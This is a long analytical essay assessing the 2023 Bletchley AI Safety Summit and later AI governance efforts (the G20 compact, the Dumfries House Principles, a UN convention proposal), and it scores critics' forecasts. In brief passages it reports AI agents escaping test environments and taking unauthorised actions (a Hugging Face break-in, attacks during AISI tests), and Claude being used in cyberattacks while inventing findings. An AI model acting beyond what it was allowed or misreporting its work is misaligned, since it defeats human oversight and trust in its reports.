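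The UN meeting competes more with the summit series as it now is than with the original Bletchley summit. New Delhi offered a large, inclusive meeting about every aspect of AI, and the UN can claim more legitimacy in offering one. Bletchley was distinctive because it brought the developers into a small room with the governments most able to supervise them, which a UN meeting is unlikely to do. Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Geneva will have hosted both the UN meeting and a summit in the series by the end of 2027, which should make the overlap hard to ignore.

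### Britain turns to the G20

In September 2026 Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to broker a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). At the UN General Assembly that month he offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. A few hours earlier, Donald Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*).

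Burnham's case for Britain was that it is America's closest ally and has deep ties to the EU and working relations with China, India and Brazil. Chatham House had made a similar argument in 2023, saying Britain might broker between the United States, China, EU regulators and the companies. The week Burnham made his case, the White House's request to withhold new models from AISI became public, which was awkward for a country hoping to act as an honest broker.

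On 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) named the intended agreement the "Manchester Compact". It would be based on the four principles that Burnham offered MPs that day, now called "guardrails": human control, transparency, independent verification and AI for good.

Burnham added in front of MPs that independent experts might check developers' work from inside the laboratories, according to the transcript published by Byrne. He said companies themselves had told him that governments needed to intervene, and he had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before. He thought the matter urgent because companies now use AI to build their next models, and AISI had advised him that nobody knows how far this could go without human involvement.

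His language had softened since September. He now spoke of starting a conversation rather than of a "single set" of standards, and he openly borrowed the word "guardrails" from Trump. That was probably sensible, since the aim is to get the United States to sign.

The guardrail on human control restates a concern of the Bletchley Declaration. Those on transparency and verification go further than the Declaration, which only encouraged companies to be open and mentioned no independent checks on how they manage risk. They resemble laws that California and Illinois have already passed. Nobody has agreed to them yet, but if the G20 did so in a form that obliged governments to act, it would be a bigger step than any of the four summits took.

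### Can the G20 agree?

G20 leaders will meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), and the United States will hand the G20 presidency to Britain there. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the summit. Burnham is also offering other countries AISI's expertise, which gives them a practical reason to listen.

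The G20's membership is more favourable than it might look, since 15 of its 19 countries agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The exceptions are Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Africa. But Britain cannot choose the G20's members the way it chose its guests in 2023, and Russia was never part of the Bletchley discussions. Because the G20 normally adopts its declarations by consensus, one reluctant member can weaken or block a text.

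The United States is the reluctant member that matters most. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can use the presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but needs the support of both the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, describes a "coalition of the willing" and lists the obstacles: American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, disagreements within Britain and a tight timetable.

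A coalition of willing countries would be easier to assemble than a G20 consensus, and rules shared by twenty countries would cover a large market. But most frontier models come from America and China. A compact without them would mostly bind governments with no frontier models to regulate, while one that both could sign might look like the New Delhi declaration. Britain has to find something between the two, and the September agreement between America and China on a channel for AI incidents suggests that prompt reporting is the guardrail with the best chance of being agreed.

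There are also disagreements within Britain. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found in October that the government was presenting itself as a global leader on regulation while struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Six days after Burnham called for independent verification, his business secretary opposed making independent testing a legal duty in Britain. The two positions are compatible, because a country that fears losing access to models if it acts alone has a reason to want everyone to act together. But other governments may still ask why they should accept at the G20 what Britain will not put into its own law.

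### The Dumfries House Principles

Britain's other attempt began in September 2026, when King Charles invited leading figures in AI to Dumfries House in Scotland to see whether they could agree on a set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British body that arranges private discussions on international affairs, then ran further confidential talks. The result appeared on 4 December, with a reception at Buckingham Palace.

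The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says the ten principles recognise AI as an engine of progress but call for prudence at the frontier, human accountability, and a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. Under the principles, AI should serve the environment as well as people, and models should be "safe, honest and transparent by design". They are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. According to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), humans should keep responsibility for the decisions with the greatest consequences.

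It is unclear how far the companies have committed themselves. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites the BBC as saying that Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft are signatories, and adds that it is uncertain how binding the principles are. The Ditchley Foundation is more cautious. It names companies whose people contributed to the principles, and quotes OpenAI's George Osborne, a former British chancellor, as saying that the company welcomes them. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said that engineers would still have to turn the principles into practice by deciding who is accountable at each stage and making sure that somebody can intervene.

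Unlike Dumfries House, an American scheme sets companies tasks and deadlines, as Seoul did. In September the White House agreed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with major developers, and in December its AI task force set the deadlines. Companies must have internal safety teams and partnerships for outside evaluation by 31 December, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse notes that nobody knows what happens to a company that misses a deadline.

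The September meeting may have mattered more than the text. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave the meeting some of the credit for AISI's renewed access in October, though he had good reason to be gracious about it. If he is right, an invitation from the King helped Britain get access to frontier AI that three years of summits had not secured.

### A convention, though not a British one

On 26 September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that governments "must explore all options", including a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. A framework convention is a treaty that sets out broad principles and creates institutions, but leaves detailed obligations for later. For example, the UN adopted its climate convention in 1992, and separate agreements later set emissions targets.

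*Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Balakrishnan thought it too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the United States and China and companies' financial interests. He argued that governments should instead concentrate on rigorous testing before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene. He thought an institution might also be needed to set common technical standards, as existing agencies do for telecommunications and nuclear energy, and that every state should have a stake in it, including those without advanced models.

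This was an idea for discussion, with no draft text, and "explore" is a cautious word. Other governments had moved in the same direction. At the same assembly, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, called for a common legal framework. According to Garekar, the EU and more than 20 countries, including Singapore, signed a declaration led by Finland and Norway that calls for binding government oversight of frontier models. The British MPs who reported in November included an international convention among their options, but the British government has focused on the compact.

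Unlike a summit theme, a convention outlasts the governments that sign it, but it can be slow to produce results. The climate convention took more than two decades to produce the Paris Agreement, and AI models now change within months. A convention could also easily go ahead without the United States, which would leave the same gap as in a coalition of the willing. Whether there will be a convention is *not yet decidable*.

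### Which of these come from Bletchley?

The G20 plan has the strongest claim to be a result of the Bletchley summit. It relies on AISI for its warning, the proposed standards and the help Britain is offering other countries. Without the Bletchley summit, AISI would probably be smaller, and the prime minister would have had less to offer in Miami. The G20 presidency rotates among members, so the summit played no part in that.

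The Dumfries House Principles have a weaker connection to the summits. The Ditchley Foundation helped to arrange a preparatory discussion among researchers, including Chinese ones, before the 2023 summit, and several of the same companies took part. But the initiative came from the King, and such a meeting could have happened without any of the summits.

The UN dialogue and Singapore's idea come from the UN's own negotiations and from governments that want everyone to have a say. Bletchley gave these governments at most a vocabulary. Singapore did help to found the testing arrangements at Bletchley, and Balakrishnan's first two worries, loss of control and misuse for weapons, were also concerns there. His third, political and economic disruption, was not on Sunak's list of priorities.

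### Did Britain's influence peak in 2023?

Gill suggested that the summit series might already have passed its high point. Events bore this out, except that the high point came at Seoul, where Britain still co-chaired and governments did more on safety than before. By Paris, Britain could not shape the summit's text and was unwilling to sign it.

The doubt about whether other countries would humour Britain again is *partly borne out*. The White House did not in September 2026, but the companies still came when the King invited them, and other institutes were content for Britain to coordinate their network. McBride's doubt about what Britain brought is also *partly borne out*. Britain had testing expertise that few governments could match, but little control over the models it wanted to test.

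The verdict on wider AI diplomacy is *not yet decidable*. Gill thought Britain was unlikely to lead a regime that included both the United States and China, and so far it has not. The Manchester Compact is an attempt to do so, and the result should be known by the end of 2027.

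## Was it a photo opportunity about distant risks, as critics said?

McBride and Gill had doubts about Britain's standing. Other critics objected to the summit itself. They said that it was for show, that it excluded people already affected by AI, that it focused on remote dangers at the expense of present ones, and that it served the largest AI companies. These complaints are easy to confuse, but a person could accept any one and reject the rest. Most are judgements about the summit as it was in November 2023, so scoring them means working out what each would lead one to expect afterwards.

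### What people said as it closed

Several people who had expected little were pleasantly surprised. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, said that the summit had exceeded his expectations. Helen Margetts, an Oxford professor who attended the first day, said in *Professor Helen Margetts shares her insights on the AI Safety Summit* that she had arrived with low hopes because of its narrow focus on existential risks. Connor Leahy, who runs the safety company Conjecture and thinks AI threatens humanity's existence, told TIME that Britain had done "something really phenomenal". He added that such a meeting lays the groundwork for policy but does not make it. TIME similarly concluded that the summit had made limited but meaningful progress.

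The Spectator published opposite verdicts within a day. In *What has Sunak's AI summit achieved?*, Isabel Hardman noted that Sunak had wanted one safety institute but ended up with two, one British and one American, and that nobody could enforce a voluntary agreement on testing. She thought it would take "a lot more summits" to learn whether the agreement meant anything. The magazine's Australian edition ran her article under a harsher headline, *Sunak's AI summit has achieved little on its own* (2023). The other article, *Sunak's Bletchley Park gamble pays off* (2023), called it "no mean feat" to get the United States and China to agree a declaration, and suggested that Bletchley might look prescient in a year.

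Hardman's caution proved justified. Three more summits had taken place by September 2026, when events showed how easily Britain's early access to models could stop.

Academics were just as divided. In comments collected by the University of Oxford (2023), Ciaran Martin argued that the alternative to the summit was "nothing at all", not a better event. In King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit*, Raquel Iniesta listed three major outcomes, while Juan Grigera called the summit a missed opportunity. *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found "good optics, less substance" and a jumble of platitudes.

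These verdicts partly reflect what each speaker had hoped for. People who had feared that China would stay away, or that the talks would collapse, were easily satisfied.

### Was it only for show?

Mark Lee, a professor at the University of Birmingham, called the summit a "photo opportunity" in New Scientist. According to EM360Tech's *Why the UK's AI Safety Summit Failed Before it Started*, he called it that because he thought the event was stage-managed when the country needed "an open debate" about the risks of AI.

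The summit involved a good deal of staging. The British government published the Bletchley Declaration as the first day began, so that day's round tables could not have changed it. The main sessions took place behind closed doors. Vidushi Marda of the non-profit REAL ML, who attended some of them, told TIME that most of the important decisions were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room". The venue was part of the staging too. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, accused the government of stretching the legend of Bletchley's codebreakers to help it get close to American AI companies.

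Sunak ended the two-day summit by interviewing Elon Musk for nearly an hour. In Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a 'historic moment' or largely symbolic* (2024), Margetts objected that a political leader was interviewing "a tech mogul and not the other way around".

Most summits work the same way, which partly answers this criticism. Diplomats settle the text beforehand because 28 governments cannot draft one in an afternoon, and ministers speak more freely when reporters are not in the room. The organisers also presented the event as a beginning. The UK government wrote in its summary of the preparations that the discussions would continue afterwards and that the new institute would examine each new type of AI.

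The charge that the summit was a photo opportunity is *not borne out*, if it means that nothing but pictures came of it. AISI has tested models for almost three years, the scientific report has had two full editions, and the companies made more demanding promises at Seoul. Lee's more specific complaint, that the summit was not an open debate, is *borne out*. The two days were closed and carefully staged, though they still produced something useful.

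### Who was not in the room

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, coordinated it with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and the American union federation AFL-CIO also signed. The letter, available in full on the TUC's site, says that "the communities and workers most affected by AI have been marginalised" and that the involvement of civil society had been "selective and limited". The signatories wanted those communities to take part on equal terms, both at Bletchley and in whatever followed.

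Kate Bell of the TUC says it "shouldn't just be tech bros and politicians" who shape the future of AI (Cantwell-Corn 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*).

Matt Clifford, one of the organisers, responded in early October that the venue was small and the aim was a tightly focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). He expected a rough split between ministers, company heads, academics and civil society. The organisers also responded that people could contribute beforehand. The UK government counted 24 preparatory events, with partners including the Royal Society, the British Academy and the Alan Turing Institute, and said that it had engaged with hundreds of people and organisations. Ministers attended most of the events.

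The guest list partly supports both sides. The UK government invited 46 academic and civil society bodies, slightly more than it invited from industry. Two of them, AI Now and Mozilla, had signed the letter complaining about exclusion, and Lee's university was there too. But at least 17 of the 46 were universities or parts of universities, and others were research funders, academies and think tanks. The list includes no trade union. Marda also asked why a supposedly global conversation had drawn its civil society guests mostly from the United States and Britain.

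The organisers' case for a small, technical meeting is reasonable for much of the programme, because a union has little to add on testing whether a model can help design a pathogen. The case is much weaker for the round table on AI's effects on society. Reporters also asked Sunak about jobs at the closing press conference, so the subject was predictable.

The later summits are a useful test, because they show whether Bletchley's guest list was a teething problem:

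- **Seoul, 2024.** The UK government's list of participants has nine academic and civil society bodies and 18 from industry. Again there was no union.
- **Paris, 2025.** Trade unions attended, and the deputy head of the International Trade Union Confederation, which had signed the 2023 letter, spoke about protecting workers, according to Scoop's *Trade Union Rights Are Key To Technological Transformation*. The hosts put particular emphasis on civil society, but DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025) still saw limited opportunities for outside groups.
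- **New Delhi, 2026.** Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*, give a recorded total of 600,000 participants, and also report criticism of corporate capture and of the physical exclusion of civil society.

Accounts differ on how well the New Delhi summit included civil society. The Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026* describes a forum for close to 300 academics and civil society participants, and a second event, an official satellite of the summit, with more than 400 people. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* reports that India opened new routes for such groups, particularly from poorer countries, but that they still had little power over agendas and outcomes. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* (2026) says strong engagement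 with affected communities was "woefully absent from the start".

The charge that Bletchley marginalised workers and affected communities is *borne out*. Unions got into the later Paris summit, and hundreds of campaigners held events around the New Delhi one, but neither final text shows much visible effect. Wider participation alone did not bring the "powerful say" that the letter had asked for.

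### Were the risks distant?

The letter described the summit as "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier AI. It claimed both that the dangers were speculative in 2023 and that they were a long way off.

The claim about evidence was largely right when the letter came out. Even Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI and a guest at the summit, told reporters there was no evidence that models the size of GPT-4 posed "any significant catastrophic harms". According to TIME, he was worried about models 10 to 1,000 times larger, which he expected within three or four years. Half a year later, Bengio's interim report still found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated hacking.

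The organisers replied that waiting for evidence would mean acting too late. A witness explaining the summit's timing to a UK parliamentary committee called 2023 an "inflection point". GPT-4, the best public model, had finished training in the summer of 2022, and much more powerful models were due in 2024. That week, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also argued that nobody should want to start this conversation "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

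The critics' claim that the risks were distant has held up worst for hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to target about thirty organisations, with the AI doing most of the work. In the summer of 2026, after two models had completed AISI's multi-stage attack simulation, fears about hacking twice led the Trump administration to restrict or delay the most advanced models, as Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports. Those decisions are stronger evidence than any company's warning, because the administration had championed deregulation and did not want a reason to intervene.

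The hacking evidence has serious critics, though. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused companies such as Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into stricter rules, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Anthropic itself reported that only a few of the attacks had succeeded and that Claude sometimes invented its findings, which gave his criticism some support. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence on a later model in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

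The evidence on biological weapons is weaker and consists largely of developers' precautions, which do not prove that the danger is real. Anthropic, for example, treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for such weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. Critics were right to ask for this kind of evidence in 2023, and the result supports them, although the trial used models from mid-2025 and newer ones might do better.

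Agents have also left their test environments, which would have sounded like science fiction to many of the letter's signatories. The Hugging Face break-in and the attacks during AISI's tests were failures of control in that the agents did things nobody had authorised. In AISI's tests, though, the models already had internet access, so they did not have to break out. Both incidents were also far from the permanent loss of control that, according to the scientific report, is still beyond current systems.

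The criticism that the risks were distant is therefore *not borne out* for hacking, which went from a theoretical worry to a reason for government intervention in under three years. It is *not yet decidable* for biological weapons or for a loss of control that would threaten humanity. The letter can fairly be read as calling only *existential* risks remote, which would exclude hacking, a more familiar kind of security problem. But the summit's scope was wider than existential risks, since the Declaration singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns.

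### Did present harms lose out?

The signatories mentioned specific harms, such as being "fired from your job by algorithm", loan decisions based on a postcode, biometric surveillance and predictive policing. A statement on the Ada Lovelace Institute's site made the same point, citing a decade of evidence on discrimination, privacy and competition, and called for governments to start by enforcing existing laws.

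Some of what happened around the summit fitted the critics' complaint well. One of the King's College researchers noted that the police minister had endorsed facial recognition as part of the government's AI summit. When Sunak was asked about jobs, he called AI a "co-pilot" and gave the example of a worker using it to clear a backlog of benefits tribunals. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group had just warned that public bodies were using automated decisions in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias.

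The organisers replied that they had not ignored these harms. Participants in the preparatory events raised bias, deepfakes and job losses, and the UK government said its new institute would cover social harms too. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute thought the summit's scope had widened late to include nearer-term risks, and welcomed the change. The Americans had also pushed for attention to these risks, and Vice-President Kamala Harris said in London that the American institute would help regulators combat algorithmic discrimination.

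Neither government kept this up. When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed AISI in February 2025, the government announced that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and no longer on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change. If so, AISI had already been doing little on bias, which would probably not reassure the people who wrote the letter. The American institute changed its focus in a similar way.

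The new remit still covered some present harms. AISI set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI, including fraud and the creation of child sexual abuse images, both of which were already hurting people. But the remit no longer covered the harms that institutions do to individuals through ordinary, lawful use of AI, which were the letter's main subject.

It is harder to establish whether money also moved from work on discrimination to frontier testing. The £100 million for AISI's predecessor dates from spring 2023, before Sunak announced the summit, and no published budget seems to show such a shift.

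The critics assumed that attention to frontier risks comes at the expense of present harms. The Paris summit is a good test of that assumption because it moved frontier safety to the margins. If the critics were right, present harms should have received more attention. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a shift from safety to "action", meaning the adoption of AI. ARTICLE 19's *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights*, from another signatory of the 2023 letter, reported investment announcements, a turn towards deregulation and only "lip service to human rights". Frontier risks and present harms both received less attention. The EU, meanwhile, put rules for frontier models and for AI in hiring and credit into the same law, so a legislature can evidently address both.

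The expectation that present harms would lose out is *partly borne out*. They lost attention, most clearly at AISI, but there is no proof that they lost money. Bletchley was only modestly to blame. It inclined AISI towards extreme risks from the start, but the formal change came fifteen months later, in the same week as the Paris summit, when governments on both sides of the Atlantic were talking about growth and security.

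### Who wanted rules, and whom did they favour?

The accusation of regulatory capture came from two directions, and the accusers wanted opposite things.

LeCun thought too much regulation was a danger. He told the Financial Times in October 2023 that rival companies wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", which he put down to a "superiority complex". On the Sunday before the summit he accused Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying". LeCun argued that if rules made it too risky to release models openly, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control AI. According to CNBC's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*, he feared that open-source AI would be "regulated out of existence". LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving its own models away, so he too had a commercial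 interest in the argument.

Kak feared too little regulation, or the wrong sort. She told TIME that industry had completely captured the conversation, and that if companies set the tone, "we're going to see regulation that further entrenches industry interests". Felipe Thomaz, an Oxford marketing professor quoted in Science in Parliament, also thought the new agreement might benefit the largest firms.

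Hassabis denied seeking regulatory capture and said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. He wanted people to work on near-term harms such as bias and deepfakes, on misuse by bad actors, and on the longer-term problem of keeping very capable systems under control. The British organisers' best defence was that they were not proposing any rules for companies to shape in their own favour. Their summary of the preparatory events included a warning that complex rules could favour large foreign companies over start-ups. They had also invited well-known supporters of open models, including Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI. UKTN counted 34 technology companies among the guests, 18 of them large and established.

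Still, the government was keen to please the industry. On the eve of the summit, Michelle Donelan told a reception at Google DeepMind's headquarters that the biggest risk was missing out on AI's opportunities. The summit also spent little time on open models, which were central to LeCun's argument. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told TIME that the summit had not left enough time to discuss the details.

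The companies' responses to proposed laws do not fit LeCun's story well, because companies that secretly wanted heavy regulation would not have fought the heaviest bill on offer. That bill was SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 and which would have made developers of the largest models liable for some catastrophic harms. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Of the three companies whose chiefs LeCun had named, only Anthropic eventually gave the bill cautious support, and it also endorsed the milder law that California passed in 2025. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice that summer, and Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

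The laws that passed also fall mainly on the largest developers, and New York's revenue threshold exempts start-ups until they are very large. No law has banned open models. The export controls of June 2026 hit Anthropic, which would be surprising if the company had captured its regulator, as it was accused of doing.

LeCun's forecast that open models would disappear under regulation is *not borne out*. A few companies do dominate frontier AI, but the cost of computing power explains that better than any law does. Kak's forecast is *partly borne out*, because California makes companies follow safety frameworks that they write themselves. This favours companies that had already written one, but it entrenches them less than a licence that only rich companies could afford.

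The stronger case for worrying about capture dates from 2026. Within five weeks that summer, the chiefs LeCun had named all published detailed proposals for regulating frontier models, as Axios reported. They agreed that outsiders should test models before release and that a single American-led body should set standards and be able to limit access to dangerous systems. They disagreed about who should have the final say:

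- Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release from the first day.
- Hassabis wanted a body that industry pays for and the government oversees, like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Its reviews would start as voluntary and might become a condition of selling a model.
- Altman wanted an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would certify countries and companies.

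Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis hoped to see the new body working before the end of the year, and that he said he had been briefing the Trump administration and European officials for months. LeCun had accused him of this sort of lobbying in 2023. Large developers already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder. But the companies may be right that outside testing is necessary, since AISI, which has nothing to sell, has also warned that AI could outpace human oversight. A rule can improve safety and also benefit the companies that asked for it, so their motives do not determine whether it is wise. Whether such regulation would entrench large developers is *not yet decidable*, because none of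 the proposals has become law.

In comments published by the CFA Institute (2026) in January, LeCun repeated that regulating research and development creates "regulatory capture by big tech". But he also said AI needs regulation wherever its deployment may greatly affect people's rights. That would cover a worker dismissed by an algorithm, so on deployment he now asks for much the same thing as the unions that wrote to Sunak in 2023.
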